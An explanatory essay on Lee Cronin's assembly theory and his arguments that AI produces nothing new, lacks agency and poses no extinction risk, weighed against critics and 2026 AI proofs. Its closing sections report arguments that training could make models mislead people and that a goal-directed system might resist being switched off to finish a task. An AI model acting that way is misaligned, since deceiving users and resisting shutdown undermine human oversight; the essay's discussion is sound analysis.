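# Lee Cronin's case against AI doom and AGI claims

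## Lee Cronin and assembly theory

Leroy "Lee" Cronin (born 1973) is a chemist at the University of Glasgow who works on automated chemistry and the origin of life. He also publicly disputes claims that artificial intelligence may wipe out humanity ("AI doom") and that it is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. In podcasts and posts, Cronin argues that today's AI produces nothing truly new, has no intentions of its own and poses no risk of extinction. His case relies on ideas about novelty and causation that also appear in assembly theory, a framework he first published in 2017 and has since developed with Sara Imari Walker, an astrobiologist at Arizona State University. Other scientists dispute the theory, some fiercely.

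Cronin earned his doctorate at York in 1997, then worked in Edinburgh and Bielefeld. He moved to Glasgow in 2002 and has held the university's Regius Chair of Chemistry since 2013. His best-known machine is the chemputer, a robot that carries out chemical syntheses from code. Chemify, a spin-off he leads, launched in 2019 and raised £33 million in 2023 to "digitise" chemistry.

Chemists publish their syntheses as prose, with instructions such as to add a reagent slowly at 0 °C, stir for two hours and filter. The chemputer's software extracts the operations, quantities, temperatures and times from this prose and writes them in XDL, a programming language that Cronin's group designed for chemistry. An XDL file lists what should happen to the chemicals without naming any pump or valve. A separate hardware description records which flask holds which reagent and how the tubing connects the flasks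 to the reactor, the filter and the evaporator. The control program uses both to turn each line of XDL into commands, such as opening a valve, drawing up ten millilitres or heating the reactor. Another laboratory with the right modules can run the same XDL file.

Anyone who hopes to find life on another planet, or to make it from scratch in a laboratory, needs a way to recognise it that does not assume Earth's biochemistry. The Viking landers' experiments on Mars in the 1970s gave ambiguous results partly because nobody knew how Martian soil behaves when nothing lives in it. Cronin proposed looking at how hard the products of a chemical system are to make, whatever its chemistry.

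### Counting steps and copies

The assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused. For example, the word ABRACADABRA, built from single letters, has an index of 7. Three joins make ABRA (A+B, then R, then A), three more add C, A and D to make ABRACAD, and a seventh attaches a second copy of ABRA. Adding one letter at a time would take 10 joins. The same eleven letters in the order ABRACADRBAA have an index of 10, because no sequence longer than one letter repeats. For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds, and two pieces join by sharing an atom.

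A high index alone is not evidence of much. A long run of accidents could produce one very complicated molecule. The theory therefore adds the copy number, which is how many identical examples are present. Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, a paper in *Nature* with Cronin and Walker among its authors, combined the two in what they call the assembly equation:

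A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / Nₜ

Here A is the "assembly" of a collection of objects. The sum runs over the collection's N kinds of object; aᵢ is the assembly index of kind i, nᵢ is its copy number, Nₜ is the total number of objects, and e is Euler's number, about 2.718. Each extra assembly step multiplies an object's contribution by e. Subtracting 1 from the copy number makes the contribution zero for a kind that appears only once.

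Suppose a collection contains a thousand objects. If they are all different and each has an index of 20, A is zero. If they are all copies of one object, A is about 7 when that object's index is 2 and about 485 million when it is 20. The weighting is based on the idea that the number of things one could build grows very rapidly with each step, so undirected joining should almost never produce the same complicated object twice. If such an object turns up a million times, something in the surroundings, such as an enzyme, a cell or a factory, is making it repeatedly. Carbon dioxide is also abundant, but it takes so few steps to build that its abundance needs no such explanation.

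"Selection" in this theory assumes much less than Darwin's. Sharma and colleagues do not model what an object is good for, only whether some objects are likelier than others to be used in the next round of building. In one simulation, they grew chains from a single type of unit. The undirected version joined two chains picked at random, while the directed version always joined the newest chain to a random one. Over as many as 10,000 steps and 25 runs, the directed version reached a higher maximum assembly index while making a smaller share of the chains along the way. They acknowledge putting the selection in by hand, so the simulation shows the pattern selection would leave but not how selection starts.

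They do propose that selection can start only if a system discovers new objects at about the same rate as it copies old ones. If discovery is much faster, the system uses up its material on one-offs. They say this is why the formose reaction, which makes sugars from formaldehyde, ends as tar. If copying is much faster, the system fills up with simple objects.

### The 2021 test

The main experimental evidence predates the equation and comes from *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (Marshall, Mathis and colleagues, 2021). The paper began by modelling chance formation with three million branching trees of possible reactions, in which some reactions were up to ten thousand times more likely than others. In the model, a molecule with an assembly index between 15 and 20 had about one chance in 10²³ of forming. That is about one molecule in a mole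 of material, far below what any instrument detects.

They then needed to measure the index in a real sample. A tandem mass spectrometer isolates one kind of ion, breaks it up and records the fragments as peaks. A molecule with many different parts should produce many distinct peaks. For more than 100 small molecules and peptides of known structure, the correlation between the number of peaks and the calculated index was 0.89.

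The team used those hundred-odd molecules only to calibrate the method, and derived the threshold from separate mixtures. The living or life-made samples included *E. coli*, yeast, seawater, home-brewed beer, Scotch whisky and the plant compound Taxol. The team compared these with laboratory mixtures made without enzymes, extracts of quartz, limestone, sandstone and granite, and "dead" material such as coal and burnt yeast. They analysed a further group blind, including a piece of the Murchison meteorite and sediment about 14 million years old. For each sample, they fragmented the strongest ions, up to 15, and took the highest estimated index. Only samples of biological origin had an index above about 15.

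A high score is supposed to be decisive evidence of life, but a low score does not rule life out. Bay sediment and some of the whisky scored below the threshold, although life had made or altered both. The paper's discussion nevertheless says the system avoids false negatives, which is hard to reconcile with the whisky result. The claim about high scores rests on the finding that no lifeless sample in this particular set scored above the threshold.

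The reported figure varies between papers. Cronin and Walker (2026), in *The Physics of Causation*, give about 13 as the highest index found in lifeless material, citing the same 2021 work. They also derive a formula for the limit. In their model, each further step divides the expected number of copies by a fixed factor, so any finite sample runs out of copies at some depth. They chose the factor, 13, to match the formula to the spectrometer result. Extending the formula to larger samples, they get about 71 for a sample with as many molecules as there are atoms in the observable universe. That figure is extrapolated from the 2021 data, so it doesn't independently support them. Cronin's group still uses "about 15" elsewhere. Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, where they train a machine-learning model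 to estimate the index from the simpler spectra that planned missions to Titan and Europa would send back.

### The dispute

A file compressor also stores ABRA once and uses it twice. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues centre their criticism on this resemblance. Their papers, including *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory* (Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues, 2024), argue that the theory adds nothing to existing measures of information. One of these measures is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Nobody can compute it in general, but Lempel–Ziv compressors, which date back to the 1970s, approximate it by finding repeats.

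Cronin, Walker and their co-authors answered with counterexamples in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* (Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues, 2025). They compare the strings ZBZBZC and ZZZBBC, which both have three Zs, two Bs and a C. Huffman coding, a standard method that gives common letters shorter codes, turns each string into nine binary digits. But the first string takes four joins to build, because ZB can be used twice, and the second takes five. On a string of one repeated letter, ten steps of Lempel–Ziv–Welch compression cover 55 letters, while ten joins build 1,024. They also prove that finding a string's assembly index is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast general method for it, whereas everyday compressors are fast.

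This refutes the claim that the index is identical to those particular algorithms, but it is a much weaker answer to the broader charge. Kempes and colleagues concede that one might regard the index as an optimal compression strategy. Their better argument is about physics. Suppose a polymer's units spell out the first 100 digits of the number e. A short program can print those digits, so the polymer's algorithmic complexity is low. But before life there were no computers to run the program, and chemistry would have had to build the chain piece by piece. On that view, a compression score is the wrong guide to how easily a molecule forms, even where the two calculations give the same result. They add that chemists can measure the index with a spectrometer without first knowing the molecule's structure.

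The mineralogist Robert Hazen of the Carnegie Institution for Science and his colleagues challenged the threshold by looking for lifeless molecules that score above 15. They found some, by calculation rather than experiment, among heteropolyanions, clusters of metal and oxygen atoms that assemble in water before some minerals crystallise. *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* (Hazen, Burns and colleagues, 2024) reports indices as high as 20 for a cluster in the rare mineral ewingite and 21 for one in ilmajokite. Those figures come from the 2021 team's algorithm, which tends to overshoot by a step or two, but the exact method still gives 18 for both. Symmetry keeps the indices of most minerals low, which helps the theory a little. A tourmaline cluster with more than 100 bonds needs only 11 steps by the exact count, because the same pieces recur.

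Walker, Mathis and colleagues, including Cronin, replied in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life* (2024) that the threshold of 15 had only ever applied to organic molecules with covalent bonds (in which atoms share electrons). Minerals, they said, have different building blocks and would have their own threshold. They also insisted that an index must be measured, and argued that heteropolyanions pair up with other ions in solution in so many ways that nobody could count identical copies. Cronin has studied these clusters for years, and in 2021 he had discussed how they could in theory exceed 15.

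Hazen's group did not accept this. In *Reply to 'Experimental measurement of assembly indices are required'* (2024), Hazen, Burns and colleagues point out that the bonds in question are largely covalent, that Cronin's group had published software for calculating the index, and that crystals up to a millimetre across imply at least a billion copies of the cluster in the water they grew from. They add that if the theory covers only organic molecules, it cannot be the sole test for life of an unknown kind. They concede that organic and mineral molecules may well have different limits, and that the lifeless clusters seem to have indices below 25, which some biological molecules far exceed. The exchange undermined the idea that one number works for all chemistry. It did not refute the underlying conjecture that lifeless processes have some upper limit, and Hazen's group considers that plausible.

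Evolutionary biologists were angry instead about the wording of the *Nature* paper. It opened by describing scientists as struggling to reconcile evolution with the laws of physics, a struggle many biologists did not recognise. It also spoke of forms emerging without a "design blueprint", a phrase with creationist associations. In *Did a Top Science Journal Publish a Creationist Paper?*, published in a Princeton student weekly, Smith (2023) counted more than 300 quote tweets, ranging from confusion to accusations of creationism.

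The work contradicts the accusation. Cronin and Walker reject William Paley's argument that a watch implies a watchmaker, in favour of an explanation without a designer. They define selection as whatever reduces a set of options to those that persist, with Darwin's mechanism as one case. The confusion is easier to justify, because the words "selection and evolution" in the title led biologists to expect a theory of their own subject. Jaeger (2024), in *Assembly Theory*, a mostly critical but patient assessment, observes that the theory does not include populations, individuals or genes and almost certainly will not help anyone measure selective pressure in the wild. Jaeger also sees a strength in this, since a method that assumes so little can apply to many kinds of system.

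The newest criticism comes from the Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty. His *What time is it in Assembly Space?* (2026) argues that *The Physics of Causation* fails a check that first-year students learn, that both sides of an equation have the same units. The paper is dated 25 November 2026 and cites a 2023 blog post in which the biologist PZ Myers dismissed assembly theory. Myers probably meant this paper when he mentioned a new critique of Cronin that same day in Pharyngula's *Sunk without a trace* (2026).

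The problem is how Cronin and Walker derive the factor e^a. They start with a number of "virtual copies" that grows as (1 + h)^t, where h is a growth rate and t is clock time. Then they set h equal to both the smallest time needed to form an object and 1/P, where P is a number of possibilities. This makes h a rate, a duration and a pure number at once. From this they get t = aP, so the growth formula becomes (1 + 1/P)^(aP), which approaches e^a as P becomes very large.

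Moriarty considers two readings of t and finds problems with both. If t is clock time, the units do not match, and letting P grow without limit would make every object take forever to form. If t is only a count of ticks, the algebra works, but the result is the compound-interest limit that Bernoulli found in the seventeenth century, and the promised link to physical time is lost.

The second half of the critique, which matters more for chemistry, concerns reaction rates. Cronin and Walker separate objects that can arise spontaneously "in finite time" from those that need selection. Yet any process with a steady rate above zero has a finite average waiting time, however long. An object's chance of forming depends on how fast reactions go, which depends on temperature and energy barriers. A molecule with a high assembly index and low barriers can form sooner, and in greater numbers, than a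 simple one whose formation requires crossing a single high barrier. Cronin and Walker deliberately leave out such probabilities because they regard them as facts about an object's surroundings, not the object itself. Moriarty replies that these surroundings determine which pathways matter actually follows.

Moriarty seems plainly right about the derivation. The objection about rates is also strong, though it applies less evenly to the earlier papers. The 2021 chance model did let reactions differ in likelihood, and the *Nature* paper included rates of discovery and copying, but neither took its rates from the chemistry of a particular molecule. The spectrometer result does not use the factor e^a, so its validity depends on the samples. The objections mainly weaken the 2026 paper's larger ambition to make causation a measurable property of matter, like charge. Assembly theory was built to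 detect selection in objects, not to measure minds, but Cronin and Walker now extend that ambition to "agential, intelligent, and technological forms" as derivatives of life.

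## Whether AI can produce anything new

The main source for Cronin's argument about AI and novelty is the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Lee Cronin*, a long interview from December 2023. Cronin acknowledged that he was thinking aloud for much of it. He begins the argument with physics and discusses chatbots only near the end.

Predicting exactly what two colliding golf balls will do would require knowing their positions to infinitely many decimal places. Cronin points out that a golf ball has a finite number of atoms and cannot store an infinitely long number. He concludes that the starting conditions of the universe never fixed what would happen later. On his view, we fail to predict the future because the universe is generating new things, not because we are ignorant, and the past looks deterministic only because it has already happened. He credits the physicist Nicolas Gisin with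 much of this, and sides with the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who rejected completed infinities, against David Hilbert, who accepted them. Cronin says it follows that "it will snow in New York next week" is not yet true or false. This is what he means by calling time "fundamental".

Cronin also argues that anyone who believes in free will has to accept that time is fundamental, because nobody could choose anything if the starting conditions settled everything. In his view, free will acts at the boundary between past and future, where a person has some choice about what to build next. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach had objected that randomness would only make people random. Cronin partly agrees and proposes "constrained opportunity" instead, but he doesn't explain how that differs from chance within limits.

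Cronin defines novelty as "a genuinely new configuration that is not predicted by the past". He says it arises when objects with different causal histories meet, and that the more their histories differ, the more novelty they generate. In his view, human brains generate novelty constantly because they keep encountering unexpected things in their surroundings, and so they "mine the future". He argues that language models mine only the past because everything they produce was already in the training set, which he calls interpolation rather than novelty.

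The golf-ball step is weak because a ball can have a position without storing it as a string of digits. Gisin's proposal that physical quantities carry only finite information is serious but unproven, and Cronin says he would love to find an experiment that could test it.

The bigger problem is that these points apply to machines as well as people. If the future is open, it is open for a data centre too, and computer chips also have a finite number of atoms. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, and they receive questions and data that nobody could have listed in advance. Cronin still needs to explain why a brain can turn an open future into new ideas and a computer cannot.

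### What assembly theory contributes

Assembly theory supports one part of Cronin's argument, that history affects what can be made next. The theory describes a space of possible objects far too large for all of them to exist, and it requires an object's parts to exist before the object does. Cronin's example is Taxol, which he thinks exists only on Earth because it depends on a long series of accidents in the history of life here. But the theory doesn't show that the future is open, that people have free will or that brains have special access to novelty. A molecule's assembly index would be the same in a fully deterministic universe.

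The theory also has no established measure of how different two causal histories are, though Cronin's group may have a basis for one. The group estimates how far back biological samples share a common origin by comparing their "joint assembly space", meaning the building steps that their molecules share. Cronin doesn't apply this to novelty in the interview. If he did, a model trained on both organic chemistry and Sanskrit poetry might score well for novelty, because those subjects have such different histories.

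The assembly index also could not show that a machine, rather than a person, originated a text or a proof. Cronin says his group has begun applying assembly theory to language and to theorems, which it tries to build from a minimal set of axioms. Even if this works, the index would depend only on the finished object, so ABRACADABRA scores 7 whoever types it. Copy number is even less useful for files, since anyone can copy a poem a million times, whatever its quality.

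A high score would at most show that selection had acted somewhere in the text's history. For machine-written text, Cronin attributes that selection to the people who wrote the training data and corrected the model. But human authors also build on other people's work. In an earlier interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that the complexity of a cup lies partly in the long line of people who made cups before it. The same is true of a mathematician's proof, and the index cannot divide the credit between the latest author and everyone who came before.

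### The prime numbers

Cronin told Fridman that he could show "on the back of a piece of paper" why a language model can never produce anything truly novel. He gave the example of a model trained on the numbers up to 1,000 by being given all the primes. He said it might start to guess well, but it would not know what a prime number is and would never produce anything outside the dataset.

This is partly right. The list contains 168 primes, and many rules fit it. One is "any number above 1 that no smaller number from 2 to 31 divides exactly". Nothing in the list shows that this rule is wrong, because it picks out exactly the primes up to 1,368. It first fails at 1,369, which it accepts as prime even though it is 37 × 37.

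However, a child who saw only the list would be in the same position. People learn what a prime is by hearing the definition, or by guessing a simple rule and testing it on new numbers. A language model's training text contains the definition many times. Cronin's example describes a small program that sorts numbers into two groups, which isn't the kind of system he and Fridman were arguing about.

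Fridman replied that a system might produce an algorithm for primes. This is a good reply because a few lines of code that try every divisor up to a number's square root can, given enough time, correctly test whether any whole number is prime, even one that appears in no dataset. Language models could already write such code in 2023. Cronin said he could answer this on paper too, but moved on to what reasoning is.

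He could have said that methods for finding primes are more than two thousand years old and appear throughout the training data. That would have given up the claim that a model can't go beyond the range of its examples, but kept the more interesting claim that it can't originate a method or result that nobody has written down.

### Cellular automata and electron clouds

The cellular automaton is one of two cases of Cronin's own that make his definition of novelty hard to apply. It is a row or grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Some very simple rules produce intricate patterns that nobody knows how to predict without running the rules. Fridman asked how this fits with Cronin's view, which gives so little weight to starting conditions.

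Cronin first dismissed automata as "pseudo-complexity" generators whose rules people had invented, but then said that they are "mining novelty in the future by iteration". They need a starting row, a rule and time to run, and the need for time supports his view that time is a real resource.

Cronin applies a looser standard of novelty to cellular automata than to chatbots. A cellular automaton is completely deterministic, so anyone with the rule and the first row can work out every later row. Its output counts as new only if novelty requires nothing more than the lack of a shortcut to the result. Language models also meet that standard, since in general nobody can tell what one will write without running it. The stricter standard, which Cronin applies to chatbots, requires a result that the past did not fix. Cellular automata fail it, and Cronin would have to show that human ideas meet it.

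The other case is a machine-learning system from his laboratory. Chemists usually represent a molecule as a graph of atoms joined by bonds. Cronin's team instead used electron density, the cloud of charge around the atoms, because it varies smoothly and so suits a neural network. They trained a model on a large database of molecules with up to nine heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen), using densities from quantum-mechanical calculations.

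A chemist gives the system a "host", such as a protein with a pocket. The model starts with random noise in the pocket and turns it into a plausible electron cloud. The team steers the process towards clouds that stick to the host electrically without overlapping it. A second model, similar to the one behind ChatGPT, translates the cloud into a line of letters that specifies a molecule. The chemputer can then try to make the molecule.

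Although the training molecules had at most nine heavy atoms, the system generated good ones with twelve. Cronin was delighted and said that extrapolation had worked relatively well. This contradicts his claim about primes a few minutes earlier that a model never produces anything outside its dataset. On whether the molecules were truly novel, he said, "Not really because they were constrained by the host." He added that they were new to his team and that how novel such outputs are "remains to be seen".

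His reason would also rule out novelty in human work. A chemist who designs a drug for a protein works under the same constraint, as does anyone who proves a theorem, since the proof has to end with the theorem. His reason also conflicts with his own account of human creativity as constrained opportunity. He could more plausibly have said that twelve atoms are not many more than nine, and that chemical bonds probably look much the same in slightly larger molecules. That would make the result a modest extension of the data, and novelty a matter of degree.

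### The audit-trail test and the proofs of 2026

Cronin said he would change his mind if a system, human or machine, produced something truly novel that he could not predict even with a "full audit trail from the past".

No computer program could pass Cronin's test if it is taken literally. A complete record would include the model's internal numbers, the prompt and the random draws behind each word. Rerunning the model with these gives the same output, apart from small rounding differences between machines, so the program would fail even if its output were a cure for cancer. Nobody has a comparable record for a person, so nobody knows whether people would pass either. Cronin presumably meant something that could actually happen. A more useful test would be whether an expert who knew all the published work could have predicted the result.

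Mathematics is a good test of this version because mathematicians keep track of what nobody has proved, and Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer check every step. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are distributed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, put the Lean proof at 17.4 million lines. His title mocks "stochastic parrots", a dismissive 2021 term for language models. The result is awkward for anyone who used primes to illustrate what models cannot do. But Alpöge may have supplied some of the ideas, so a proof released three days later is a cleaner test.

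That proof concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into one number. Both take every possible choice of entries with exactly one in each row and column, and multiply the entries in each choice together. The permanent is the sum of all these products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the rest. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) calculates that the grid with 1, 2, 3 in the top row, 4, 5, 6 in the middle and 7, 8, 9 at the bottom has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

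A 3 × 3 grid has six products, but a 20 × 20 grid has more than two quintillion. The determinant can be calculated quickly without working out every product, but nobody had found a fast method for the permanent. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists if the calculation uses only additions and multiplications. Such a calculation may reuse any intermediate result, much as the assembly index allows parts to be reused. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that can be computed in a reasonable number of these steps, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. "VP ≠ VNP" therefore means that the permanent has no such fast method.

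On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), where n is the width of the grid and c is a positive constant. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both proofs have Lean versions. According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, Anthropic credits its 70-page paper to Claude alone and says that its researchers helped improve the presentation.

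Not all the ingredients of Anthropic's proof are new. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it uses a variant of Volker Strassen's "asymptotic spectrum", an existing tool for comparing algebraic problems as they grow, to split the problem into two cases. The proof handles one case with an argument about matrix rank and the other with diagonalisation, which means constructing something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Aaronson calls diagonalisation "the oldest trick in the book" in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), though it follows a "highly nontrivial" compression step.

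Yet nobody had put these pieces together in 47 years. The best-known research programme on the problem relied on algebraic geometry, which Anthropic's proof hardly uses. According to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Tom Gur of Cambridge told *New Scientist* that the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques.

A defender of Cronin could argue that the proof may already have been implicit in the literature. The two proofs appeared about four hours apart, their techniques look similar, as Aaronson noticed, and the systems that produced them had learned from much the same literature. This is a fair point, but it also applies to people. Darwin and Wallace arrived independently at natural selection after reading some of the same books, and nobody denies that the idea was new.

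Most experts already believed VP ≠ VNP, so only the proof could surprise them. The next day's result was less expected. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n to some power, and finding the smallest possible power had been a central problem since the 1960s. Many of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident that it was 2. OpenAI had shown in October that 9/4 was achievable, and it now proved that no smaller power is possible. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected ruling out 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had not considered that 9/4 might be proved optimal. These specialists knew the literature and did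 not expect the result, which is about as close as anyone can get to Cronin's test in practice.

These successes were part of a wider wave. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The count includes work by people with heavy AI assistance, so it doesn't measure what AI did alone. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, which weakens the suspicion that AI merely searches for counterexamples.

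Outside researchers Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for connecting all the points of a network at the lowest total cost. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers checked the argument and then simplified it.

### What a defender could still maintain

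The best evidence on Cronin's side comes from less clearly defined work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and judges the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the leading models in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the best of six newer models reached 82%, but none met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

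This sounds much like Cronin's description of mining the past, but it comes from one organisation's tasks and graders, and it shows what current models tend to do, not what they can never do. The contrast with mathematics may arise because a checker can reject a bad proof, so a system can keep trying until one passes, while nothing comparable rejects a dull research plan. If that is the reason, it fits Cronin's wider theory better than his view of AI. He told Fridman that selection creates novelty in the universe, and generating many attempts and keeping those that survive is a form of selection.

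Cronin also cannot easily argue that the proofs only recombine old tools, because assembly theory treats every complicated object as a combination of earlier parts, and he attributes novelty to the meeting of separate histories. He cannot easily argue that a theorem was always contained in its axioms either, because that is the Platonic view of mathematics, which he rejects. He sides with Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement becomes true only when someone constructs a proof.

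A defender might instead argue that AI can't produce fundamentally new techniques. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow concedes that he didn't foresee AI finding proofs at all, but he still believes that P versus NP needs techniques "that AI won't come up with on its own". P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he compares using language models to tackle it to getting cavemen to work together to reach the moon. But he doesn't expect to see a human proof in his lifetime either, so his pessimism isn't evidence that humans have a special ability.

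When OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. That low success rate is a reason not to exaggerate what the systems can do, but it doesn't make the successful proofs any less new.

Cronin's claim is most defensible when it is about choosing questions. Valiant proposed the conjecture about the permanent and other people spent decades explaining why it mattered, so Claude answered a question that humans had already singled out. People admire great scientists largely for finding such questions, and Epoch's results suggest that models are still poor at the easier task of recognising which findings matter. Unlike the proof on the back of a piece of paper, this claim could be overturned by evidence, for instance if mathematicians began to spend years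 on conjectures that a model had proposed.

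## Whether AI has agency and is close to AGI

Choosing a question requires a purpose, and Cronin denies that AI has any purposes of its own. In the 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he complained that computer scientists keep describing AIs as if they could make decisions. He called this a "category error", which means crediting a thing with a property that nothing of its kind could have, such as giving Tuesday a colour. His argument has three steps:

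1. Reasoning requires intention.
2. A model's intention comes from the person who programmed it or the person who prompted it.
3. So the model neither reasons nor decides anything, and the decisions belong to people.

Fridman asked whether a prompt could give a model an intention. He said ChatGPT responded only when prompted, but someone could start it and let it run. Cronin answered that the intention would still come from outside the model, because somebody would have started it.

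Cronin's argument is close to circular. He said that the intention comes from the prompter "if the model isn't reasoning", but his reason for thinking it isn't reasoning was that it has no intention. He also said that nobody understands how humans make decisions. If so, it is hard to see how he can know that machines are the wrong kind of thing to make decisions.

### Goals that come from outside

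Human intentions have outside causes too. A courier drives to an address because a customer typed it into an app, but still chooses the route. People also get many of their deeper aims from their genes, parents and teachers. If an outside origin ruled out agency, people wouldn't have agency either. This is especially awkward for Cronin because assembly theory explains every complicated object by the history that produced it.

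Joscha Bach, whose objection about randomness Cronin partly accepted, has a more useful definition of an agent. In the *Joscha Bach* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he describes it as "a controller with a set point generator". A thermostat is a controller because it switches the heating on or off to bring a room to a set point, the temperature someone has chosen. It isn't an agent in Bach's sense because it cannot choose the set point itself.

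On this definition, a language model working as a coding agent falls in between. The user gives it the main goal, such as fixing a bug, and the agent sets smaller goals that aren't in the prompt, such as reproducing the error or finding the change that caused it. People also set smaller goals to serve drives they never chose, such as hunger and curiosity. The difference between people and a coding agent is one of degree, though a very large one, because people do this over decades and across every part of life.

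### Goals that come from being alive

Cronin's best reply would be to drop the point about origins and ask whether anything is at stake for the system itself. He may already be starting to make this argument. According to a summary of an interview with him in Natural 20's *Why AGI Is a Fantasy* (2026), he holds that true intelligence evolves from life's "struggle to persist". A bacterium falls apart if it stops finding food, whereas nothing happens to a chatbot that gives a wrong answer. On this view, the bacterium's goal is its own even though it inherited it from its ancestors.

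Ali Hossaini, an engineer at King's College London, gives this idea a physical basis in *Modelling the Threat from AI* (2025). The paper uses a definition adapted from the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, under which an autonomous agent makes the compounds it needs to sustain itself, captures energy to do work and can reproduce. A bacterium meets this definition, but a virus does not, because it is inert until it enters a cell. Current AI systems don't meet it either, since they work towards goals that people assign. Hossaini adds that intelligence alone does not motivate behaviour.

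In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry draws a similar distinction based on evolution. He argues that people use the word "goal" for both the lasting drives of evolved creatures, which are tied to self-preservation, and the narrow, context-dependent targets of AI systems. He gives the example of a moth with deceptive markings on its wings. The moth has no idea what it is doing, but its genes have something like an interest in the deception, because they leave more copies when it works. A language model that misleads someone has no such stake once it is in use, so in Boudry's view it only appears to deceive.

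This is less clearly true during training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers to favour outputs that score well. If graders reward a convincing falsehood, the model becomes more likely to produce others. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that this kind of selection acts on parameters and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". That is a good reason to doubt that training gives models a survival instinct. But training could still make them tend to mislead people, and Boudry concedes that the appearance of deception "can be worrying enough".

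The appeal to life gives Cronin a principled difference between organisms and today's AI, but it doesn't show that reasoning depends on that difference. Bacteria don't reason, though they have agency in Hossaini's sense, and the models that proved VP ≠ VNP seem to have reasoned without being alive.

Hossaini and Boudry don't find the difference entirely reassuring either. Hossaini thinks machines with biological agency and little intelligence are a nearer threat than superintelligence. Evolution produced agency long before thought, and simple systems can do complex things. Bees, for example, can solve counting tasks without any concept of number by scanning objects in a particular flight pattern, and researchers reproduced the ability in a network of four artificial neurons. A machine that could also fuel and copy itself might spread like an invasive species. Hossaini therefore proposes engineering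 standards to limit machines' ability to take energy directly from their surroundings, and energy audits to look for agency that has emerged by accident. Boudry thinks real drives could evolve over millions of rounds of copying and selection, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

### Intention, goal-directed behaviour and sentience

Cronin tends to conflate three properties that can occur separately: intention that starts in the system itself, goal-directed behaviour (adjusting one's actions to bring about a result), and sentience (the capacity to feel). A heat-seeking missile is goal-directed, but someone else chose its target and it feels nothing. A guide dog can suffer, though a trainer taught it most of what it does at work.

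The outline of Doom Debates' *Lee Cronin vs. Liron Shapira* (2024) includes a comparison of a rescue robot's intent with a clock's. The contrast is helpful however "intent" is defined. A clock does the same thing whatever happens around it, but a rescue robot that finds a corridor blocked will look for another way in, so predicting its movements requires knowing what it is trying to reach.

Cronin brought up sentience when Fridman talked about friendships with AI systems. He said a dog is sentient but chatbots built with current technology are not going to be, and he wasn't sure anyone could ascribe legal rights to a chatbot. Several prominent researchers hold similar views about consciousness. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will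 be*, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) say evidence from neuroscience suggests that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming is more cautious. In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) doubts both that AI is obviously not conscious and that it probably already is.

These arguments matter much more for how people should treat AI than for what AI might do to people. If intelligence can exist without experience, as Seth and colleagues suggest, a system could be very capable even if it felt nothing.

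Most arguments that AI is dangerous depend only on a system having goal-directed behaviour and enough ability to cause harm. Misuse, a danger Cronin accepts, requires even less of the system because a person supplies the purpose. An idle computer would need intentions of its own to turn against humanity, but the more serious arguments start with a task that somebody assigned. A system is more likely to finish almost any long task if nobody switches it off, so it could resist being switched off without having any instinct to survive.

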